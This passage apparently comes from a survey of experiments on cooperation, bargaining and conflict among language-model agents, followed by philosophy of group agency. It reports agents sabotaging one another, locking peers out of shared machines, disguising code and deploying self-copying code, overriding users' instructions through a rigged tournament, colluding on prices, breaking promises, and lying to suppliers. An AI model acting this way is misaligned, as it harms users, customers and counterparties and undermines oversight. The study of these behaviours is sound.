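In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made what they believe is the first comparison of several such devices on the same agents. They used four games in which self-interest works against the group, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. The players were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They prompted each model to maximise its own points, and the models played in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

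Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round and each agent saw its partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they played under the winning one. Tewolde and colleagues proved that fully rational agents could sustain cooperation under every device except the simpler reputation system, for which they proved a slightly weaker result. But everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate.

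In the next table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows a calculation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Device | All six models, equally common | After users switch to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
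| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators therefore held up best among self-interested agents in a mixed population. The gap between mediators and repetition is uncertain because the figure for repetition has a reported error of ±0.14. Switching to better earners eliminated the few cooperative agents when there was no device, but eliminated agents that defected or played badly when there was a contract, a mediator or repetition. GPT-4o's share of the population fell, for example, because it often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was clearly its best choice.

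The failure of reputation is the most worrying result for open markets, where agents keep meeting strangers. The models punished defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time, but they cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Showing the models more history reduced cooperation. Making future rounds more likely also reduced it, when it should have had the opposite effect. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people gave somewhat more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

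Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and in the shared-fund game 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In a game where one player has to trust another to share a return, most models' contracts did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

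The experiment shows what the devices can do when they work perfectly. The software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, and no agent could change its name or falsify its record. None of the agents had been trained specifically to exploit the devices.

### Managers who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with the power to punish can keep others to their word. In its game, five agents receive 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds and choose how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by 60% before they split it equally. Each token contributed returns only 0.32 to the contributor, so an agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. In most versions, one agent is the manager, who can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment. Each token spent takes 3 from the target,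 so the manager can cancel the gains of two free-riders at a time. The manager pays for punishment out of its own earnings, so its threats need to be credible too.

With no manager and no messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every round, Grok 3 in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus in none. In groups of a single model, adding a manager raised Grok's rate to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. But 13% to 33% of Qwen's public promises still didn't match what it contributed. Across all the experiments, Qwen broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any other model.

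In groups that mixed five of the six model families and elected a manager, 99% to 100% of decisions were cooperative. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen and barely changed it in the one that didn't. These figures somewhat overstate how cooperative the agents were, because any contribution above zero counted as cooperation.

Agents kept private promises much less often than public ones. Before an election, they could offer each other deals, such as a vote in return for a later reward, but nothing enforced them. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish, agents kept only 18%. Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round made such offers more common. Claude went from 20.0 to 23.8 offers per 100 turns and Qwen from 12.0 to 26.0. Three models that had made no offers began to make them, while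 GPT-4o made none with or without the salary.

Making punishment public seemed to help a little. When everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% either way. With about five trials per setting and no estimates of variance, the smaller differences could easily be chance, but Grok's jump from 16% to 100% probably isn't.

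### Commitments during a bank run

In a bank run, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each depositor is content to leave their money in as long as enough others do, but none can be sure that they will. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated this situation with fifteen depositors over twelve rounds. If too many withdraw, the bank has to sell assets at a loss and may fail. A second simulation has a borrower with eight creditors, who can demand repayment or extend their loans. In a third, a project goes ahead if investors pledge 14 of a possible 15 units in time.

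The researchers compared three kinds of voluntary commitment with a baseline in which agents could not communicate or make agreements. In paid offers, the bank, borrower or project founder promised money to agents that bound themselves to stay. In unpaid agreements, the same party asked agents to commit without payment, and they could leave with one round's notice. In coalitions, the depositors, creditors or investors organised themselves and could also leave with notice. Seven models each played every version five times, so the next table shows successes out of 35.

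| Situation | No commitments | Paid offers | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank survives | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| The borrower repays everyone | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| The project goes ahead | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Paying for commitments did worse than asking for them in the first two cases. Promising money added to the bank's or borrower's debts and made it more fragile, so it made few offers. In the third case, paid offers launched the most projects, but barely sooner than the baseline. Total payoffs were higher under the two unpaid schemes because less money sat idle. Paid commitments were also more legally binding than the two unpaid schemes, which allowed early exit, so a stronger bond did not mean a better outcome.

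Timing seems to have mattered more. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Of the 29 baseline runs in which the borrower failed, 26 ended before its first assets paid out, so a later commitment would have been useless. The link between early commitment and success is only a correlation, however, because models that commit quickly may also be ones that would have stayed anyway.

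The results also varied between models. Coalitions saved the bank in all 25 runs with the five non-GPT models, but in only 1 of 10 with the two GPT models. Five projects failed under each unpaid scheme, all of them Claude Sonnet's, but Claude's projects always launched when the founder paid. Every agent in a run used the same model, so Fu and colleagues did not test whether a few GPT depositors would start a bank run when the other depositors had formed a coalition.

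It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from making commitments binding. Agents in the baseline saw only the previous round's totals, while the commitment schemes also let them learn how much others had pledged. The software guaranteed that these figures were true and blocked withdrawals by anyone still committed. Testing the same messages without enforcement would show whether the agents needed the commitment or only the information. The diners' broken promises suggest that information alone might not be enough.

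## How language-model agents bargain and fight in experiments, 2024 to 2026

The diners and bank depositors in the experiments above chose from a short list of moves, with payoffs the researchers fixed. Other tests give agents much more freedom, on shared computers and in simulated or real markets. These tests look more like real deployments, but they make it harder to tell why a deal failed.

In principle, a researcher could find out why agents fight by changing one thing at a time. If a fight stops once promises are binding, the agents had a commitment problem. If it stops once each side can see what the other knows, private information was the obstacle. If another model settles the same dispute with nothing else changed, the first model reasoned badly or had learned bad habits in training. Most of the experiments below changed only the model, so they are better at detecting poor reasoning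 than at separating the other two causes.

### Crisis simulations

The best-known early test is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model at a time run eight fictional countries. Each country chose daily actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often through arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic.

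The simulation had no agreed payoffs for peace and war, so we can't tell whether the countries passed up a deal that both sides preferred. An arms race might have come from the mutual fear that Fearon and Powell describe, or from a model imitating the war stories in its training text. The models are also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

### Three agents and one program

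In August 2026, Anthropic reported a dispute with a much clearer structure. It gave three instances of the same Claude model their own computers and told each to convert the same Python program, stored on a fourth computer, to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model, and based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

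With every model, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, repeatedly shutting down each other's programs, removing each other's access to the shared computer, and disguising their own code as something harmless or as another agent's work. Some of the code they deployed could copy itself.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out. In an ending by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes were still unresolved when time ran out.

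Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a company's live system, customers could lose service during such a lockout, even if the agents later agreed to a truce.

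In many of the successful truces, the agents left each other messages. They explained their conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly while its peers had acted with integrity. A Mythos Preview agent considering whether to revoke the others' access noted that this might harm "real colleagues", so it apparently thought they might be people.

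These fights started because the agents had private information, but unlike B in Fearon's model, they had little reason to hide it. An agent could easily have explained its behaviour by telling the others that its user wanted the program in Rust. In the successful episodes, the agents did share this kind of information.

The set-up also contained a commitment problem. An agent that locks the others out first can finish its work undisturbed, while one that stops to negotiate may lose its access. Fearon's two gunslingers are in the same position, and the agents in the experiment had no way to commit to not locking each other out.

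But Mythos 5 had the same instructions and the same opportunity to strike first as Opus 4.6, and its runs nearly always ended in a truce. The incentives therefore can't fully explain why the older models kept fighting. Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others. It suspects that to succeed, models also need the judgement to stop and defer to a person when instructions are ambiguous. This explanation seems right but may be incomplete, because the models could also differ in what training has taught them to value.

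It is also unclear how Mythos 5 would do against other models, because each Mythos 5 agent faced two copies of itself. If each agent were willing to settle with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, that probability would have to be about 99.3% for all three to settle 98% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that is willing only 30% of the time would cut the truce rate to about 30%. Real agents react to each other, so a patient one might persuade an aggressive one to settle, or might start fighting back. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it on its own models and classified the endings, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat it with a mix of models.

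In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects such conflicts to become harder to foresee. He argues that as developers train models more aggressively with rewards for completing tasks, ever subtler mistakes in agents' instructions could cause surprising conflicts, even where everyone means to cooperate. He also points out that training agents to resist exploitation may make them more attached to their current goal and therefore less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct, redirect or stop them.

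### A tournament to end the fight

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and to leave the program to the winner. In the episode that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

The losers of the tournament accepted the result, unlike the loser of Powell's lottery, who would rather fight. Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device, but it involved no deposit or contract, and it is not obvious what would have stopped a loser from going back to sabotage. The agents evidently cared about something besides their assigned language, perhaps ending the fight or keeping to their agreement.

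Whether this was good for the users depends on what else could have happened. Suppose the finished program is worth 90 to the user whose language wins and nothing to the other two, and an endless fight leaves all three with nothing. A fair draw would be worth 30 to each user. A tournament that gave Rust an 80% chance of winning and the other languages 10% each would be worth 72 to the Rust user and 9 to each of the others. Those two would still do better than in an endless fight, but much worse than with a fair draw.

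In its private reasoning, the Rust agent had looked for measurements that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents could perhaps have spotted this, since they ran on the same model, but they accepted the contest.

Any of the agents could have served the users better by stopping to report that the instructions conflicted. The three instructions might have come from a mix-up that one message would have cleared up, or the users might have preferred to keep the program in Python. By running the tournament, the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. Anthropic counts any resolution that all the agents agree to as a truce, so the 98% presumably includes tournaments as well as episodes in which the agents asked for a person. It doesn't measure how often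 people got to decide.

An agent that abandons its instructions to keep the peace is also a weak representative, unlike Schelling's messenger with fixed instructions. If a rival firm knows that the agent will concede once a dispute becomes disruptive enough, the firm has a reason to start one. But an agent that never concedes behaves like Opus 4.6. An agent can avoid both problems by asking its principal, though it then has to wait for an answer.

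### Sellers who were supposed to compete

In the web-service example, the two agents' distrust of each other hurt both of their principals. Distrust among sellers protects customers, because each seller expects the others to undercut it. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, the standard model of price competition, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit.

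Suppose four sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, share 100 customers per round. If all charge 14, each sells 25 units and earns 100. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 399. Because undercutting pays so well, the only stable price in a single round is close to 10, where nobody earns much. A high price can hold if the game continues. Suppose another round follows with probability *p*, and all prices fall to 10 for good once anyone undercuts. Charging 14 is then worth 100/(1 − *p*) in total, compared with 399 for undercutting, so the sellers should keep the price up if *p* is at least about 75%. With *n* sellers, the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/*n*, or 67% for three and 88% for eight, so larger groups should find it harder to collude.

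With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and they needed no binding promise to do so. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt all of them and offered to coordinate who served which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded after it removed every direct means of communication, using a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since competing sellers would also end up at the same price, near 10. A public list does make collusion easier, because each seller can see immediately when another has cut its price. Anthropic's agents also tend to make the same choices, which may have helped them arrive at the same price without discussing it.

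*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices without being asked to. In one exchange, an agent proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round. The prompts described the agents as pure execution algorithms whose only goal was to maximise total profit. This might have kept some models from considering competition law when they otherwise would have, but firms may well write similar prompts.

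Oversight during the game reduces collusion by some models. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a repeated pricing game between two sellers and compared three kinds of oversight: logging the agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and revision moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. A regulator would therefore need to know which model a seller uses before choosing how to supervise it. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, argue that AI agents already collude well enough to undermine current antitrust law.

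### Cartels among vending machines

The longest-running test of this kind comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints. In a multiplayer version, *Vending-Bench Arena*, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

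Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulation from around February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised the sellers into a cartel to raise the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

Later Claude models varied in their willingness to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the arena to start price-fixing. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate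 the competitor's prices.

The next set of arena games involved Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the models knew that they were writing to other AIs but not which ones, because each used a human pseudonym. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

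The payoffs explain why this deal broke down. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from the cheapest of the three machines and split evenly when prices are equal.

| | Everyone charges $2.15 | Sol alone charges $2.14 | Everyone charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sol's daily profit** | $19.50 | $57.60 | $19.20 |
| **Each rival's daily profit** | $19.50 | $0 | $19.20 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the first day and then loses 30 cents a day once the others match its price. Matching is a very weak punishment, because it would take 127 days to cancel the gain. If the rivals had dropped to $1.50, Sol would have lost $19.50 a day, cancelling the gain within two days. But a price war would have cost the rivals just as much, so the threat to start one is credible only if they would carry it out. The sellers also had no outside enforcement, since the management accepted complaints but never acted on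 them.

This was a textbook commitment problem, and customers benefited from it slightly. Across the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke 2 and Kimi broke 1. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games and planned to undercut its partners on the most profitable products while making promises to them. It also bought goods wholesale and offered competitors discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, threatening a price war if they refused. This was a stronger device than a promise because a competitor that broke the deal stood to lose a discount it valued, much as the agents in the first section stood to lose a deposit.

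Claude Opus 5's $11,182 average comes from the single-player vending test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray, so the figure is not evidence that breaking promises was profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present it as the model's average in competition.

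By September the results had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and had an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

The incentive to fix prices was presumably no weaker in September than in July, so the change most likely came from the models. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the earlier lies, threats and cartels to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. He adds that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still found cartels with that model. Cartels were frequent again with Fable 5 and Opus 5. A developer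 can apparently train this behaviour away and bring it back a few months later, so a customer or regulator who tests one version should not assume that the next will behave the same.

### Lying to suppliers

All three September models still deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

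Private information makes these lies possible, because a supplier cannot see what its customer pays elsewhere. Still, a supplier who reasoned like A in Fearon's model would ignore an unsupported quote or ask to see an invoice. The supplier that matched $1.00 did neither, so the lie worked as much because of its poor reasoning as because of the customer's dishonesty. Real wholesalers might be harder to fool. But if they stopped believing quotes altogether, an honest agent with a real lower offer would have trouble proving it.

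Some misconduct went beyond false claims. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most customer refunds. The models faced little penalty in the simulation for breaking these obligations, but real suppliers could sue or stop delivering.

Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average in the single-player test, at $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, averaged $14,428.

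These results come from few games, and in at least the July series the models knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the results still matter because people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has shown that current models do. Andon Labs is not fully independent of the developers, since it has worked with Anthropic on running a real shop. Its arena is still important. Anderson writes that, apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, it is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models.

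### Agents that trade for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial, in which 69 employees in San Francisco each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In a survey, the employees rated the average deal as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

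Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and belongings but only simulated deals. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

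On average, Opus got $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the better agent was worth 12% to 13% of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices aggressive sellers had set.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

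A bargaining failure, in the sense used here, is a sale that never happens although the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The $38 bicycle sale was an unequal deal but not a failure, because the seller presumably still preferred the money. The weaker agent left its principal with a smaller share of the gain, partly because it bargained less skillfully. When both models sold the same lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and let competing buyers push the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. The employees listed more than 500 items, but the number left unsold is not a count of bargaining failures, since nobody may have wanted some of those items.

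Project Deal also could not have revealed a commitment problem, because Anthropic had promised the participants that the agreed exchanges would happen. The participants all worked for the same company and would see each other again. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that firms would have different incentives from volunteers with $100 to spend. A market between strangers would need a substitute for the employer's guarantee, such as the deposits and contracts described in the previous section.

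Other developers want agents mainly for their speed. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) describes a student-built platform that could cut negotiations between farmers and food buyers from days to 22 seconds. A crop deal is also a harder test of commitment than the sale of a used bicycle, because either side may want to back out if the market price moves before delivery.

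Even friendly agents say things that the other side can't rely on. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for replying late and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agent had nothing to gain from the story, unlike Opus 5.5 with its invented soda prices, but an agent receiving such claims would have had no easy way to tell a harmless invention from a self-serving one.

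## When a group counts as an agent, 1971 to 2026

When several sellers in these experiments fixed a price together, an observer could describe them as one cartel that wanted high prices or as separate agents that each wanted profit. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent. The later tests are more exact but require much more information about the group.

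### Predicting behaviour from goals

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers a person playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program, assuming that the program runs as designed. Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for either method. The player does better to work out the computer's best move, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he calls anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict this way an intentional system.

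He does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player who speaks of its "goal specifications" instead of its desires will make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can treat the computer as an opponent during a game and as a physical object when repairing it. Predictions from the intentional stance can fail, for example if the player misjudges what information the computer has or its design is flawed.

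This test applies to a group as easily as to a machine. The two agents with deposits in the first section pass it because together they act like one agent that maximises their total payoff.

An obvious objection is that goals are too easy to ascribe. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considers a lectern. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett replies that everyone already knew this, and that the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can.

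That reply seems to make agency depend on the observer's abilities. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning its goals, and Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people's behaviour from the movements of particles. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and words, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict each movement without seeing that they all place the same order. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

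The same argument can support a group goal. If ten agents would still reach the same result with their tasks and tools swapped, a list of their individual actions misses something that the goal captures. But Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works a little even for thermostats and lightning, so his test gives degrees of agency with no clear boundary. Too many goals also fit a simple system. The same thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, and fewer interpretations fit as a system gains more ways to sense and act. A group that only sets one price might fit many goals, while one that also bargains with suppliers and turns away rivals would fit fewer.

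### Three votes on a deployment

A group might be predictable and still have no judgements beyond those of its members. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that groups can have such judgements, starting from a problem with majority voting. Suppose three AI agents review a change to a company's software, and each accepts that the company should deploy it if and only if it is tested and authorised.

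| | The change is tested | The change is authorised | Therefore deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives a similar case from legal scholarship. Three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the claim about the evidence, another accepts only the claim about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although two reject the claim about the evidence and two reject the claim about the confession.

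If the three agents voted only on whether to deploy, they would reject the change, but the group would have no agreed reason for doing so. If they voted only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, they would deploy a change that two of the three oppose. Requiring unanimity wouldn't help, because the group would then have no view on any of the three questions.

If the group votes on the premises, its judgement about deployment depends on those votes and cannot be worked out from the members' judgements about deployment alone. Suppose Agent 1 still votes yes to everything, while the other two now reject both premises. The votes on deployment are the same as before, one yes and two noes, but this time the group does not deploy.

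A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose the decision also depends on a third premise, that the company can reverse the change, and each agent rejects a different one of the three. Each premise still has a two-to-one majority, so the group deploys the change even though all three agents oppose it.

This procedure also gives the members a reason to lie. In the original vote, Agent 2 believes that the change is tested but not authorised. Agent 2 can stop the deployment by falsely voting that the change is untested, which produces a majority against that premise. The group therefore has its own commitment problem, since its members may not be able to credibly promise to vote honestly.

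Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: a capacity for commitment, flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice for the group, and constructing that voice. The buyer's agents in the first section, which agreed on a price and then placed an order on different terms, seem to have lacked an authorised voice.

The voting results show that a group's judgements can differ systematically from those of its members. They do not show that the three reviewers form an agent, because an agent would also have to act on those judgements in pursuit of some goal.

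### What a group agent needs

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that an agent must have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and an ability to act on both. The reviewers could meet these conditions if they recorded their joint verdicts, had a rule to deploy only tested and authorised changes, and had access to the company's servers. This standard is low, and List accepts that agents range from very simple to very complex.

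He argues that group agency is more than a figure of speech. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, and political scientists treat states as rational players, as Fearon and Powell did. If nobody can explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to believe it has goals, just as people believe in gravity because physical explanations depend on it. The members of a group agent may still disagree about what the group should do.

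By this argument, many groups are not agents, including pedestrians on a street, workers on strike, and villagers who together provide something they all use. The strikers coordinate and may share an intention, but their individual choices are enough to explain what happens. List also treats successful prediction as only evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks it is what agency consists in. If a swarm behaved as though it had one goal, but nothing in it represented that goal or the relevant facts, Dennett could still call it an agent and List presumably would not.

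List describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware, and expects the two kinds to become harder to tell apart. A group of language-model agents already combines both, because its members are electronic and their organisation is social.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone sufficiently responsible. List thinks that treating the company as a responsible agent might have closed this gap in responsibility, and that similar gaps will arise with AI. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are built to act morally or someone has agreed to accept liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*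 replies that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Systems that would act differently

If the test for agency is how well goals predict behaviour, an object can pass by luck. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as though it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes the rock by defining agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, and the lectern is excluded for the same reason.

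They illustrate the definition with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Heading right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will head left. It will also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time.

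An experimenter can use changes like these to find both the decision and the goal. The mouse's choice is a decision because it responds to changes elsewhere in the system. To find the goal, the experimenter disconnects things from their consequences. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring where it ended up, so position is only a means and the cheese is the goal.

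Kenton and colleagues get less familiar results for machines. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the room's heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. The finished system is usually frozen and would not adapt to such a change, but the training process would have produced a different system.

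Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights are usually fixed too, but an agent can change its behaviour as soon as it reads that the heater is now a cooler. It seems reasonable to count such an agent as adapting, at least to changes it can learn about while it works.

### The 2026 definition of a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues extended this approach to groups in May 2026. They compare a detailed model of a system, which describes each member separately, with a coarse model that describes the group as a single unit. One translation, τ, converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarse one. Another, ω, converts changes to the members or their surroundings into changes in the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that ω can translate,

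P<sub>detailed</sub>(τ(outcome) after *y*) = P<sub>coarse</sub>(outcome after ω(*y*)).

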